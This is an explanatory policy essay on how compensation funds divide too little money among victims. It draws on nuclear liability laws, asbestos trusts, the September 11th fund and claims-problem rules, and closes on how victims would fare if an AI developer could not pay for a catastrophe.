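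The Spanish order can leave property owners with nothing. Suppose that the fund had its original $10 billion and that a quarter of the governments' $20 billion in claims was for clean-up and evacuation. The injured would receive $5 billion and clean-up and evacuation the other $5 billion, leaving nothing for the firms or for a family that had lost its home.

Prevention is ranked highly to make sure that someone does the work in time. A fund can ensure this by paying for the work directly or guaranteeing the contractor's bill. The Montreal convention lets its fund take its own measures to reduce the damage. A government that has already paid for a clean-up needs no such encouragement, so its claim could rank last, as the Korean authorities' claims did after the Hebei Spirit spill.

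## How do funds keep money for people who fall ill or claim late?

Putting injured people first only helps those who already know they are injured. Some injuries are latent, meaning they appear only years after the event. The House Judiciary Committee's *Never Forget the Heroes* (2019) reports that the US health program for people who breathed dust from the September 11th attacks assumes a delay of at least 2.5 years for thyroid cancer and 11 years for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Mesothelioma symptoms may take 20 to 50 years to appear.

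A fund that pays every claim in full as it comes in may have nothing left for people who fall ill or claim later. But holding money back is hard on people who are ill now, some of whom will die before the fund knows how much it could have paid them. The oil-spill funds have this problem to a lesser degree because their claims stop after about six years.

Suppose a fund has E to distribute and sets aside a reserve of R for late claims. If early claims total A and late claims total L, early claimants receive (E − R)/A of their awards and late claimants receive R/L. The two are equal when

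R / E = L / (A + L)

If a fifth of all claims will come late, the fund should keep a fifth of its money for them. But nobody knows that share when the fund starts paying.

### Slovakia's time windows

Slovak nuclear law fixes in advance how much money is reserved for later claims. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, half of the money goes to claims made in the first six months after an accident, 30% to claims made in the next eighteen months, and 20% to claims made from then until the end of the tenth year. If the money for one period can't cover the claims made in it, the fund cuts all of those claims by the same percentage.

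Here is how that would work for a $10 billion fund with $40 billion in claims:

| Claim made in | Money available | Claims | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | $5 billion | $20 billion | 25% |
| Months 7 to 24 | $3 billion | $4 billion | 75% |
| Month 25 to year 10 | $2 billion | $16 billion | 12.5% |

People in the last window get something, whereas a fund that paid claims in full as they arrived would have run out halfway through the first window. But a single pool would have paid everyone 25%, while under the windows some people get six times the percentage that others get. Claimants in the second window do well because few other people happened to claim in the same eighteen months, not because they are needier or more deserving.

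With these windows, everyone would get the same share of their losses only if claims arrived in the same 50/30/20 proportions as the money. Claimants could also gain by choosing when to file. Someone with a $100,000 loss would get $25,000 by filing on the last day of month six and $75,000 by filing a day later. A company with good lawyers might see the first window filling up and wait, but a family without a home probably couldn't.

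Money left over from the first window carries forward to the later ones. The Agency's summary doesn't cover a surplus from the second window, so it's unclear whether the last claimants would get that money too. The windows include no money for illnesses that appear after year ten.

### Cut-offs and small reserves

Spanish law otherwise puts bodily injury first, but claims filed more than three years after the accident are paid last, whatever they are for. A worker diagnosed with leukaemia in year four would therefore be paid after a hotel owner who claimed for lost bookings in year one. With the figures above, the claims from the first two years would use up the whole fund and the worker would get nothing.

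Poland reserves 10% of the operator's guarantee for death and injury claims. This only partly protects people who claim late, because after five years any money left in the reserve also becomes available for property and environmental damage. Injury claims never expire under Polish law, so a person who falls ill in year twelve can still sue, but the reserve may be gone by then.

The Dutch reserve is designed for latent injuries. If the other money for an accident is insufficient, the state adds up to €3.2 billion, and at least 10% of what it adds is reserved for injury claims brought after more than ten years. If the state provided the full amount, the reserve would be at least €320 million.

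Whether 10% is enough depends on the accident. If a $10 billion fund keeps $1 billion for late claims, and late claims make up $4 billion of a $40 billion total, everyone gets 25% of what they are owed. If late claims make up $16 billion of the same total, late claimants get about 6% and early ones 37.5%. Lawmakers who write a percentage into a statute have to choose it before they know what will leak or how many people will be exposed.

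### Court control under the Price-Anderson Act

In the United States, a federal court decides how much to hold back after a nuclear accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act (Title 42 of the U.S. Code), an insurer or other interested party can ask the court to find that claims may exceed the liability limit. If the court agrees, total payments can't go above 15% of the limit without its approval.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or the Secretary of Energy for accidents at the Department of Energy's own sites, then has to propose a plan for dividing the rest. The plan must set aside appropriate amounts for personal injury, for property damage and for "possible latent injury claims which may not be discovered until a later time". The court can approve the plan, change it or adopt a different one. It can also allow partial payments before anyone knows the total, as long as they are unlikely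 to interfere with a later plan.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the limit for an accident at a commercial reactor at about $16.3 billion, so the first 15% comes to about $2.4 billion. The money would arrive slowly anyway. The damaged plant's own insurance provides $500 million, and the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay the rest in annual premiums of at most $2.3 billion in total, which would take between six and seven years. The delay is frustrating for people with immediate losses, but it makes it harder for early claimants to take all the money.

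A court can set a better reserve than a statute because it knows which substances escaped and roughly who was exposed. However, the Act sets no minimum for latent injuries, and people who don't yet know they will fall ill are unlikely to argue for one in court. The procedure is also untested because no accident has caused public damage beyond the first layer of insurance. Payments for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island came to only about $71 million in today's dollars.

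### Asbestos trusts: a percentage that can change

Asbestos trusts have to pay people who are ill now and people who will become ill decades later. Future patients can't vote on a bankruptcy plan, so the bankruptcy court appoints someone to represent them. The trusts generally pay a percentage of each claim low enough that the money should last, rather than keeping a separate reserve for future patients.

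The Celotex Trust pays claims against another bankrupt manufacturer. Under its rules (2021), the trustees estimate the number, types and values of present and future claims and compare them with the trust's assets and expected expenses. They must reconsider the percentage at least once every two years.

The Manville trust shows how far off such estimates can be. Its planners had no precedent, as Smith notes in *Resolving Asbestos Claims*. When the trust stopped paying claims in full and began paying 10%, it expected to raise that rate within a few years. Instead, as Lederer (2005) told a US Senate committee, the rate stayed at 10% until 2000, and the trust halved it in June 2001 because so many more people were filing claims.

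By September 2005 the trust had received over 690,000 claims, far more than it had projected for the whole period to 2049. It had received all of its funding, about $2.2 billion, in 1988, or roughly $3,200 per claim before investment income and expenses.

For a claim valued at $100,000, the trust would have paid $100,000 at the start, $10,000 under the first percentage and $5,000 under the second. People who had claimed first kept their advantage, but the lower percentages left money for later patients. In late 2024, 36 years after it opened, the trust was still paying about 5% of a claim's value.

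When a trust changes its payment percentage, it must decide which claims the new one applies to. Manville used the filing date, so the 5% applied to claims filed after about October 2000. The Celotex Trust's *Notice of Payment Percentage Change to All Claimants and Counsel* (2015) uses the payment date for people who choose an individual review of their claim. Two people who file on the same day can therefore receive different percentages if one review takes longer. Using the filing date seems fairer because claimants have little control over how quickly a trust works, but it leaves the trust paying the old percentage on its whole backlog.

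### A first payment of 10% after September 11th

Congress put no limit on the original September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF), which paid about $7 billion and closed to new claims in December 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* (2019), the fund made awards to 5,560 claimants. About half of them represented people who had died in the attacks. Many of the illnesses from the dust had not appeared when the fund closed, so Congress reopened it in 2011 with a limit of $2.775 billion.

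The reopened fund's first payments, in 2013, were 10% of each award. That percentage involved a lot of guesswork. The VCF's *Initial Payment Percentage Analysis* (2013) started with about 681,000 people who might have been exposed in New York, then estimated how many would become ill, how many of those could prove it, how many would file and how many would qualify.

The share of eligible people who would file was especially uncertain. Registrations so far suggested that about 55% of eligible rescue and clean-up workers would file, and 9% of eligible residents and others. The analysts assumed 75% and 20% in their moderate estimate, and 98% and 60% in their high one. The 10% was based on figures that matched the moderate estimate and came to about $8.5 billion in awards. With that total, even the full $2.775 billion would eventually have paid only about a third of each award.

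The 10% proved very cautious. Awards decided by December 2015 came to only $1.82 billion, and the $795 million that the fund had for first payments would have covered about 44% of that. Because of the $8.5 billion estimate, sick people waited for money that the fund could have paid them. But in the long run the estimate was much too low. By the end of August 2026 the fund had awarded $18.56 billion, according to VCF (2026), so it would have fallen badly short if Congress had relied on the estimate.

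### Groups A and B

In December 2015 Congress extended the fund for five years, added $4.6 billion and divided claimants by the date of their award letters. Those with letters dated 17 December 2015 or earlier were in Group A, and everyone else was in Group B. The VCF's *Reauthorization Timeline* (2016) shows that the fund spent much of 2016 paying Group A in full, including people who had so far received only 10%.

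For Group B, Congress capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 for cancer and $90,000 for other illnesses, and let the fund count only the first $200,000 of annual income when calculating lost earnings. Two people with the same disease who had filed on the same day could face different rules because the fund had decided one claim before the other.

By October 2016, Group A's 9,130 awards averaged about $200,000 and Group B's first 1,573 averaged about $145,000, based on totals in the Department of Justice's *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund Begins Payments to Group B Claimants*. Some of that difference may come from the mix of illnesses. Within Group B, the fund paid people in urgent circumstances first, then the rest in order of the date on their award letters.

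Congress also told the special master who runs the fund to give priority to people with the most debilitating conditions and to check every year whether the money would last.

### The rush before the 2019 cuts

In October 2018 Rupa Bhattacharyya, then special master of the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, warned that the money might run out and asked the public how to divide what was left. She said any cuts would apply only to claims filed after a future date, which gave people who had not yet filed a strong reason to do so before then.

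Bhattacharyya (2019), in *Seventh Annual Status Report and Third Annual Reassessment of Policies and Procedures*, reports that 8,108 new claims arrived in the next four months, compared with about 2,900 at the usual rate. The surge made the promise unaffordable, so Bhattacharyya cut the pending claims as well, by 50% instead of 70%, and apologised for breaking her word.

The report's figures also show how much paying earlier claimants in full reduced the money left for later ones. The report projected $11.66 billion in awards by the end of the program. (Administrative costs bring the total to $11.91 billion, so the $11.991 billion in Bhattacharyya's testimony to Congress looks like a slip.) After administrative costs, the fund had about $7.1 billion for claimants, enough to pay 61% of every award. But it had already awarded $4.9 billion at full value, which left $2.2 billion to cover the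 remaining $6.7 billion in projected awards, or about a third of their value.

Latency made this worse, because many of the people facing the cuts had illnesses that had taken longest to appear. In 2015 the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that 2,500 to 10,000 people diagnosed with cancer from 2016 to 2025 would file a claim. By early 2019 the fund had already found 8,091 people with cancer eligible, though some of them had fallen ill before 2016. Bhattacharyya acknowledged that the cuts were "horribly unfair" because earlier claimants had received full value, as quoted in Gothamist's *'Horribly Unfair'*.

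How can a fund cut everyone by a percentage and still give priority to the sickest? The VCF's *Determination of Funding Insufficiency* (2019) describes several exceptions:

- Some payments escaped the cut altogether: the standard $250,000 for a death, the $100,000 for a spouse and any dependents, and medical and burial costs.
- The special master could still make an unreduced award in exceptional cases.
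- The fund postponed appeal hearings about pain and suffering until after December 2020, except for people with the most debilitating conditions, such as cancer.

People who were terminally ill or in severe financial hardship also got the 50% cut even if they filed late. These exceptions helped some of the worst-off claimants, but they weren't a strong priority rule. Someone disabled by lung disease and someone with a chronic cough faced the same percentage cut, and the disabled person might lose more because the fund still deducted disability benefits in full.

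### Congress removes the limit

The cuts lasted about five months. Congress' *Never Forget the Heroes* (2019), which gave the fund open-ended money in July 2019, also ordered the special master to repay the reductions. According to the Department of Justice's *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund to End Award Reductions*, nearly 1,700 people were due the difference, and the fund planned to tell them their full awards before the September anniversary of the attacks.

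The House Judiciary Committee argued that a fixed sum and a five-year extension made no sense for diseases like those of September 11th patients. A doctor who treats these patients told Congress to expect another 10,000 to 20,000 cancers over the next 25 to 50 years, plus other diseases. Nobody could give an exact number, but the new law doesn't require one. The committee chose 2090 as the final year so that almost everyone alive in 2019 who might fall ill could still claim.

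Later figures support the committee. More than two decades after the attacks, new claims rose from an average of 700 a month in 2024 to 900 a month in 2025, according to the fund's annual report (VCF 2026). Awards so far total two and a half times the old limit of $7.375 billion.

An open-ended appropriation is the only one of these methods that protects late claimants without taking anything from early ones, because taxpayers bear the risk. It was politically possible for firefighters and police officers, who had famous advocates and support from both parties, but victims of a less well-known disaster can't count on getting one.

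### When nobody refills the fund

The Manville bankruptcy also created a separate trust for property damage, which received $125 million. Education Week (1991) reports that the trust was preparing to suspend operations after a fourth round of payments. Its lawyers were to draw up conditions for resuming payments. In the meantime, the trust would keep collecting claims but not process them, so anyone who filed then would have to wait.

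## Which way of dividing a shortfall is fairest?

Lawmakers and courts have mostly worked out their payment rules one disaster at a time. Economists study a simplified form of the same choice, called the claims problem. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) traces the field to a 1982 article by Barry O'Neill, first circulated as *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980).

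The model consists of an amount of money E and a list of claims. Claimant i has a claim of c_i, and the claims add up to C, which is more than E. A rule divides E among the claimants for any such list, giving each one between zero and their full claim. The model leaves out who was injured, who is rich and who filed late, so a fund can use it to see what a formula does on its own, but not to decide whether those facts should matter.

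Four rules come up most often:

| Rule | Payment to claimant i |
|---|---|
| Proportional | (E / C) × c_i |
| Equal awards | c_i or λ, whichever is smaller |
| Equal losses | c_i − λ, or nothing if that is negative |
| Talmud, if E is at most half of C | c_i / 2 or λ, whichever is smaller |
| Talmud, if E is more than half of C | c_i minus the smaller of c_i / 2 and λ |

In each case λ is whatever number makes the payments add up to E. Under equal awards it is a ceiling on what anyone receives, and under equal losses it is the most that anyone loses. (Economists use "award" for the payment, so "equal awards" means equal payments. Elsewhere in this section, an award is still the sum a claimant is owed.)

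Each of these rules can be described as treating people equally. Proportional division pays everyone the same percentage of their claim, equal awards pays everyone the same amount, and equal losses leaves everyone short by the same amount (Gächter and Riedl, 2004, *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*).

### Three widows and one estate

Tablet describes a case that illustrates the Talmud rule. A man dies leaving three widows, whose marriage contracts promise them 100, 200 and 300 dinars. The Talmud, the ancient compendium of Jewish law, divides an estate of 100 equally. The widows get 50, 75 and 75 from an estate of 200, and 50, 100 and 150 from an estate of 300. The first division looks like equal awards and the last looks proportional, but the middle one is neither.

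According to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, scholars spent some 1,500 years looking for the method behind these numbers before the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found a convincing one in the 1980s. Their solution builds on a rule for two people. Suppose one person claims all of $100 and another claims $50 of it. The second person concedes the other $50 to the first, and they split the disputed $50 equally, so the first gets $75 and the second gets $25.

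The Talmud's figures follow this rule for every pair of widows. For example, from the estate of 200, the first and third widows receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100, so she concedes 25 to the third. They split the remaining 100 equally, so the first receives 50 and the third receives 75.

### The four rules with $10 billion

The $10 billion fund from the earlier example faces $40 billion in claims from 100,000 injured people, 5,000 firms and 10 governments. The rules divide it very differently:

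| Rule | Each injured person (owed $50,000) | Each firm (owed $3 million) | Each government (owed $2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $12,500 | $750,000 | $500 million |
| Equal awards | $50,000 | About $998,000 | About $998,000 |
| Equal losses | Nothing | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Talmud | $25,000 | About $1,497,000 | About $1,497,000 |

Equal awards pays the injured in full, which takes $5 billion, and divides the other $5 billion equally among 5,010 firms and governments, or about $998,000 each. Paying the injured first and everyone else pro rata also covered the injured in full, but it gave each firm only about $429,000 and each government $286 million. Equal awards still favours smaller claims after the injured are paid, so nearly everything the governments would have received under the pro-rata rule goes to the firms.

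The equal-losses rule has the opposite effect. Each claimant loses up to $1 billion, so the injured and the firms, whose claims are far smaller than that, lose everything they claimed. The injured would receive nothing unless the fund held more than about $34.7 billion.

The Talmud rule first limits everyone to half their claim, because the fund holds less than half of what it owes. Each injured person gets the full half, $25,000, and the firms and governments share the remaining $7.5 billion equally. If the fund had $30 billion instead, each government would get almost $2 billion, but an injured person would still get $25,000. That payment is the same for any fund between roughly $2.6 billion and $37.4 billion. It's hard to see why a victim should gain nothing from almost $35 billion of extra money.

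### Paying in rounds

A fund can approximate equal awards by paying in rounds of a fixed sum, as the UN Compensation Commission did. Suppose the example fund pays two rounds of $25,000 to everyone, which settles the injury claims, and then rounds of $100,000 to the firms and governments. After nine of these larger rounds, each firm and government has received $950,000, and the remaining money covers another $100,000 for 2,405 of them. Those 2,405 finish with $1,050,000 and the rest with $950,000, whereas equal awards would give each $998,000. A fund could reduce that gap by making the last round smaller.

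The Commission followed the equal-awards rule only roughly, since it made companies wait at the start and later let some early claimants receive far more than others.

This rule works well when a fund pays in rounds. Whenever new money arrives, the fund can subtract what it has already paid from each claim and apply the same rule to the balances. Each claimant ends up with the same total as if the fund had paid out all the money at once. Economists call this property "composition up", and proportional division and equal losses have it too.

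Under the Talmud rule, payouts can depend on whether the money arrives all at once or in installments. If the example fund had $20 billion from the start, it would pay everyone half, including $1 billion to each government. If it instead received and paid out $10 billion, then applied the rule to the unpaid balances when another $10 billion arrived, each government would end up with about $501 million and each injured person with $37,500. The fund could avoid this difference by always calculating from the original claims, but then the injured would get nothing from the second $10 billion.

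### Splitting and merging claims

A rule that favours small claims gives claimants a reason to split their claims. Under equal awards, a firm owed $3 million gets about $998,000. If it can file as three subsidiaries owed $1 million each, they get almost $998,000 each, and the firm recovers nearly its whole loss.

But if all 5,000 firms did this, each would end up with about $999,000, almost what it had before. The firms would have paid for a lot of legal work to gain about $1,000 each from the governments.

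Governments have more to gain from splitting their claims because those claims are so large. Suppose one government lets 1,000 towns and agencies file separately for $2 million each. Together they receive about $832 million, compared with $998,000 for a single claim, and every firm's payment falls to about $832,000. The Talmud rule has the same weakness when money is this short, and would pay those 1,000 bodies $1 billion.

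Under equal losses, claimants gain by merging their claims. If the 5,000 firms sold their claims to one buyer, that buyer would hold a $15 billion claim and receive the entire fund, leaving the governments with nothing.

Under proportional division, claimants gain nothing by splitting or merging their claims. If the fund pays a quarter of each claim, a $2 billion loss brings in $500 million whether one government claims it or a thousand agencies do. Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness in bankruptcy situations*, call this an important argument for the proportional rule, which bankruptcy law normally uses among creditors of the same class.

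Some other arguments from bankruptcy theory suit compensation funds less well. Thomson reports on a model in which firms compete for investors by choosing how to divide their assets if they fail, and in which proportional division can prevail. That may be a good reason to use proportional division for lenders, who choose how much to lend and to whom, but people who live near a chemical plant that explodes made no such choice.

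A fund that pays small claims first therefore needs a rule for who counts as one claimant. The UN Compensation Commission set fixed sums for people who had fled, at $2,500 a person with a ceiling of $5,000 a family. Without the ceiling, a family of six could have claimed $15,000 by filing separately. Two households with the same losses could then have received very different sums depending on how they filed.

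A fund can add together all claims by firms under common ownership, and it can set one limit for a state and its agencies. But a town that spent its own money on a clean-up may in practice be separate from the national government, and grouping them could leave the town waiting behind a ministry. Grouping works only if the fund applies it to claims as they stood when the harm happened, since otherwise owners could reorganise their companies afterwards to avoid the limit.

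### Money matters more to people who have less

The usual argument for favouring small claims is that a dollar does more good for a poor person. The UN Compensation Commission's executive secretary gave essentially this reason for paying displaced workers early.

If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already has, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone left with $5,000 as to someone left with $500,000. On that assumption, a fund would do the most good by paying the poorest claimant until that person had as much as the next-poorest, then paying both, and so on.

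Equal awards would approximate this only if small claims belonged to poor people. A millionaire with a $50,000 claim for a damaged boat would be paid in full, while a family that lost everything, including a $2 million farm, would get less than half of its loss.

It is also unclear how the argument applies to firms and governments, since people ultimately bear their losses. In the example, paying the injured first leaves each government with about $214 million less than a pro-rata rule would, or about $21 per person in a country of 10 million. Each firm gets about $321,000 less, which might be a small part of one firm's profits but a year's wages for everyone at another.

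A deeper problem is that this argument doesn't depend on anybody having been harmed. If money should go where it does the most good, a fund might have to pay a poor claimant twice their loss, or give the money to poor people on another continent. Anyone who rejects this must think the money belongs to the victims because of what happened to them. They then have to explain why the harm determines who can be paid and the most each person can get, but not how much each person gets below that limit.

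One could answer that an award gives a victim a right to share in the fund, and that need should decide the size of each share when the fund can't pay every award in full. That seems reasonable to me for people who need the money for rent or medicine, but much less so for two investors with different losses.

### The worst off come first

A related view, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to helping the people who are worst off, even if a dollar does less for them than for somebody else. Suppose $10,000 could either make a paralysed person slightly more comfortable or let a healthy family with modest savings keep its car. The family might benefit more, but on this view the fund may still have a stronger reason to help the paralysed person, whose life has gone much worse.

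Applied strictly, this rule can use up any amount of money. If 1,000 of the victims needed lifelong care costing $10 million each, their care would take the whole $10 billion. The other victims would get nothing, even those who could have avoided bankruptcy with a few thousand dollars. Few people would accept that a small improvement for one person always outweighs large losses for thousands of others who are only slightly better off.

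A milder version counts benefits to the worst off more heavily without giving them absolute priority. But then someone has to choose the weights, and the theory gives no basis for deciding whether a benefit to the paralysed person should count twice as much or twenty times as much. Claims bodies also mostly collect evidence about losses, not about how well claimants' lives are going overall. Asking about this would be slow and intrusive, and it might favour people who are good at describing their hardship. Broad classes such as "permanent disability" are cruder but easier to check.

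### Equal respect for equal rights

A third argument, unlike the previous two, is based on what people are entitled to rather than on what the money will do. If two victims have valid awards against the same fund, paying one in full and the other 14% may seem disrespectful.

In *Networks of Rights in Conflict*, O'Neill argues against the common view that rights can't really conflict and that when they seem to, one of them must be a mistake. He objects that this view leads to extreme outcomes that cut some parties out. A shortfall is a clear example of valid rights that can't all be met. Everyone's award remains just as valid, which is a reason for everyone to receive something. The equal-losses rule does very badly by this standard because it leaves 105,000 of the 105,010 claimants with nothing.

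Equal respect for claimants seems to support paying each of them the same amount as naturally as it supports a pro-rata rule, though. The pro-rata rule follows if every dollar of award is a right of equal strength, because each dollar should then be paid at the same rate.

A fund could also hold a lottery, drawing names at random and paying each award in full until the money ran out. Everyone would have the same chance of an early place. A rule that O'Neill studied keeps this fairness but removes the luck, by paying each claimant the average of what they would get over all possible orders. A real "first come, first served" fund is less fair than a lottery, because people with good lawyers or an early diagnosis get better places.

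The hardest case for proportional division is probably two people with the same injury and different salaries. Suppose a surgeon and a cleaner both lose the use of a hand, and the surgeon's award is ten times as large because of lost earnings. Paying both 10% of their awards treats each dollar of loss equally, but the surgeon receives ten times as much as the cleaner, whose payment doesn't cover the rent. The size of an award is a fair measure of what each person lost, but it may not be a fair basis for deciding who should go without.

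### A larger wrong creates a larger debt

Corrective justice is the idea that whoever wrongs someone must make good the loss. On this view, a $3 million loss creates a debt 60 times as large as a $50,000 loss, and a fund that ignores the difference is handing out welfare instead of paying debts. *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* (Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti, 2009) traces the proportional rule to Aristotle's maxim that unequals should be treated unequally, in proportion to their relevant differences. In corrective justice, the relevant difference is the size of the loss.

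Corrective justice could also support the equal-losses rule, which leaves every victim with the same uncompensated harm, as nearly as possible. The rule looks absurd when governments compete with injured people, but makes more sense for similar claimants with urgent bills. Herrero and colleagues mention public support for health care costs as a natural use.

Suppose two patients have hospital bills of $10,000 and $100,000, and a fund has $90,000. Equal losses would leave each patient owing $10,000. Equal awards would clear the smaller bill and leave the other patient owing $20,000. Proportional division would leave them owing about $1,800 and $18,200. If both patients are poor, many people would prefer equal losses, although the patient with the smaller bill would get nothing from the fund.

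But corrective justice concerns what the wrongdoer owes each victim, which is the full loss, whether or not the wrongdoer can pay. When the money runs short, the victims compete with each other for it, and none of them has wronged the others. So a company's $3 million debt to one victim does not show how much that victim should give up so that another can see a doctor.

Awards are also imperfect measures of how serious a wrong was. The UN Compensation Commission paid a fixed $2,500 for a death, unless the family claimed more in another category. A company awarded $3 million for lost sales would have been owed 1,200 times as much, though the wrong it suffered was not 1,200 times as serious.

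Much of the disagreement is about the first few thousand dollars a person receives. Arguments from need are strongest there because that money may pay for food, rent or treatment. They weaken as payments grow, and there seems to be little reason to depart from equal percentages for most large commercial claims. People's choices follow a somewhat similar pattern.

### What people choose when they have nothing at stake

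Cappelen and colleagues ran a test with 109 students at the Norwegian School of Economics. The students first did small tasks, such as counting squares or adding numbers, for five "firms". In each of 31 rounds they could earn a claim of 15 kroner. Some of the firms then went bankrupt, with enough money to pay 35%, 50% or 65% of the claims against them.

Each student also acted as an arbitrator for pairs of other students and decided how to divide what was left. These decisions affected the pair's real pay but not the arbitrator's own. From 426 decisions, the researchers estimated that about 85% of the students favoured proportional division. Some favoured equal losses, and almost nobody favoured equal awards.

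Herrero and colleagues got a similar result when they surveyed 164 students in the role of arbitrator. 90% of the students chose the proportional rule more often than any other. They also had 300 other students play games for money, including one in which players had to agree on a rule by majority. The proportional rule won overwhelmingly in that game too, especially when the instructions described the game as a bankruptcy.

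Support was weaker when the money was for pensions. In *Equality preference in the claims problem*, Bosmans and Schokkaert (2009) gave 548 Belgian and German students nine problems. In each, three people had claims totalling €6,000 a month, but only €4,500, €3,000 or €1,500 was available. About half of the students read that the three owned a firm together and also had other income. The rest read that the three were pensioners whose contributions had entitled them to different pensions.

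In the firm version, 36% of students chose the proportional division in all nine problems, compared with 19% in the pension version. No one chose equal awards or the Talmud rule throughout. The two versions differed greatly when money was very short and claims were very unequal. With claims of €500, €2,000 and €3,500 and €1,500 to divide, 10% of students in the firm version chose a more equal division than the proportional one. In the pension version, 32% did, and about half of those gave everyone €500.

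That was close to the guaranteed minimum income in both countries at the time, and several students wrote that they wanted everyone to have enough to live on. Bosmans and Schokkaert conclude that needs seem to override claims when payments are low. Most students disliked giving the same amount to people with different claims, but they also disliked giving anyone nothing.

### What people accept when their own money is at stake

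Claimants who negotiate for themselves reach more equal divisions. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, paired 90 students in Vienna and gave them a general knowledge quiz. The better performer in each pair earned a claim of 1,660 points and the other a claim of 830. Almost every pair then learned they had only 2,050 points to share. If they did not agree by computer within 15 minutes, they would receive only a fee for showing up.

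Beforehand, the students privately stated what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Their average answer was 62.8% for the quiz winner, and even the losers' average was 61.6%. The agreements they reached gave the winner 60.5% on average. This was closest to equal awards, which would have given the winner 59.5%, compared with 66.7% under proportional division and 70.2% under equal losses. However, the most common single agreement was the proportional one.

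The claims had no legal force once the money had shrunk, and either student could have held out for half. But only 11% of the agreements were equal splits. Pairs whose views of a fair division were incompatible took an average of 737 seconds to agree, compared with 435 seconds for the others.

In their other study, Gächter and Riedl compared impartial judgments with real bargains for two sets of claims. When the claims were 1,640 and 850, students with no stake gave the larger claimant an average of 65.2%, very close to the proportional share. Bargainers agreed on 57.3%. When the claims were 1,980 and 510, the impartial average rose to 75.4%, but the bargained share barely changed, at 58.5%.

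The researchers describe the bargains as closest to equal awards, but this fits the first set of claims better than the second. In the second set, with claims of 1,980 and 510, equal awards would have given the larger claimant 75.1% of the money, yet 15 of the 22 agreements were closest to an equal split. An equal split gave the smaller claimant 1,025 points, about twice their claim. This probably reflects bargaining power more than fairness, because either person could leave the other with nothing. Pairs in a control group without claims always split the money equally.

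When students were asked directly to rank the rules, 19 of the 29 who considered the more unequal claims put proportional division first, as did 27 of the 31 who considered the less unequal claims. Only three of the 60 students put equal awards first.

These studies are good evidence that people consider proportional division fair when claims come from work, skill or contributions, but weaker evidence that they would consider it fair after a disaster. Nearly all the participants were students, many of them in economics or business. Nobody had been injured, and in the pension and bargaining problems the largest claim the researchers asked about directly was seven times the smallest. In the $10 billion example, the largest claim is a government's and is 40,000 times the smallest. The pension results suggest that people would be more willing to depart from equal percentages for victims who can't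 pay their rent.

### A basic payment, then a percentage

A mixed rule could satisfy most of these intuitions. The $10 billion fund could pay the first $25,000 of every award, then divide the rest of its money in proportion to what each claimant is still owed. The first step would take $2.6 billion, and the remaining $7.4 billion would cover 19.7% of each unpaid balance.

| Rule | Each injured person | Each firm | Each government |
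|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $12,500 | $750,000 | $500 million |
| $25,000 first, then proportional | About $29,900 | About $612,000 | About $395 million |
| Equal awards | $50,000 | About $998,000 | About $998,000 |

Everyone gets something, and larger awards still bring larger payments. The injured get more than twice as much as under a pro-rata rule, while the firms get about 18% less and the governments 21% less. This rule is close to the French nuclear rule, except that France gives the basic payment only to injured people.

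The mixed rule also makes it much less profitable to split a claim. The government that divided its $2 billion claim among 1,000 towns and agencies would gain about $19 million, or 5%, compared with more than $800 million under equal awards. The fund could remove that gain by making the basic payment only to individuals, with a ceiling for each family.

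## What would victims get if an AI developer could not pay?

Every rule described so far divides money set aside for victims, but nobody has set any aside for an AI catastrophe. The victims would have to sue the developer, along with any other company they could blame, and if the developer couldn't pay them all, ordinary insolvency law would determine how its assets were divided.

### A $125 billion loss and $10 billion to pay it

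Friedman illustrates how large the losses could be with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An AI system could help someone attack infrastructure or release a virus with even worse results.

Suppose the victims could recover $10 billion from the developer. That would cover 8% of a loss the size of Katrina's, so someone with an award of $50,000 would get $4,000. After a loss the size of the pandemic's, the same person would get about $31. (The real percentage would be higher, since much of the pandemic's cost was lost economic output, for which few people could sue.)

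This also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful. A company that can pay at most $10 billion loses the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $2 trillion one.

Insurance would cover little of the gap. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is about a quarter of 1% of Hurricane Katrina's damage. Insurers provide $500 million of cover for a single American nuclear plant.

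A developer's stock-market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it depends on the profits that investors expect. The company doesn't hold that amount of money, so the figure can make it look able to pay much more than it can. Shareholders also don't have to pay the company's debts, however much their shares were worth before the disaster.

Market value matters if the business survives. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP paid roughly $65 billion over the following years because it still had oil to sell. An AI developer could also pay victims out of later profits or by selling new shares. But investors would buy those shares only if they expected the business to be worth more than it owed. They would probably doubt that if regulators had just shut down its main model.

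The chatbot company Character.AI lost most of its value without any catastrophe on that scale. It was valued at $1 billion after raising $150 million in its early years, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reposted CNN report. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million.

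### Who gets paid before the victims?

Until a company files for bankruptcy, American law works much like first come, first served. Each victim sues separately, and those who win or settle early can collect in full while the company still has money. A bankruptcy filing stops the lawsuits. The bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover payments the company made to creditors in the 90 days before the filing, but people who collected earlier usually keep everything.

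The Bankruptcy Code then sets the order of payment, which for a company is roughly:

1. secured lenders, up to the value of the property that backs their loans
2. the costs of the bankruptcy itself, including lawyers and the bills of a business that keeps running
3. some unpaid wages and most recent taxes
4. unsecured creditors, such as suppliers, bondholders and nearly all injury victims
5. in a liquidation, fines and punitive damages
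6. shareholders

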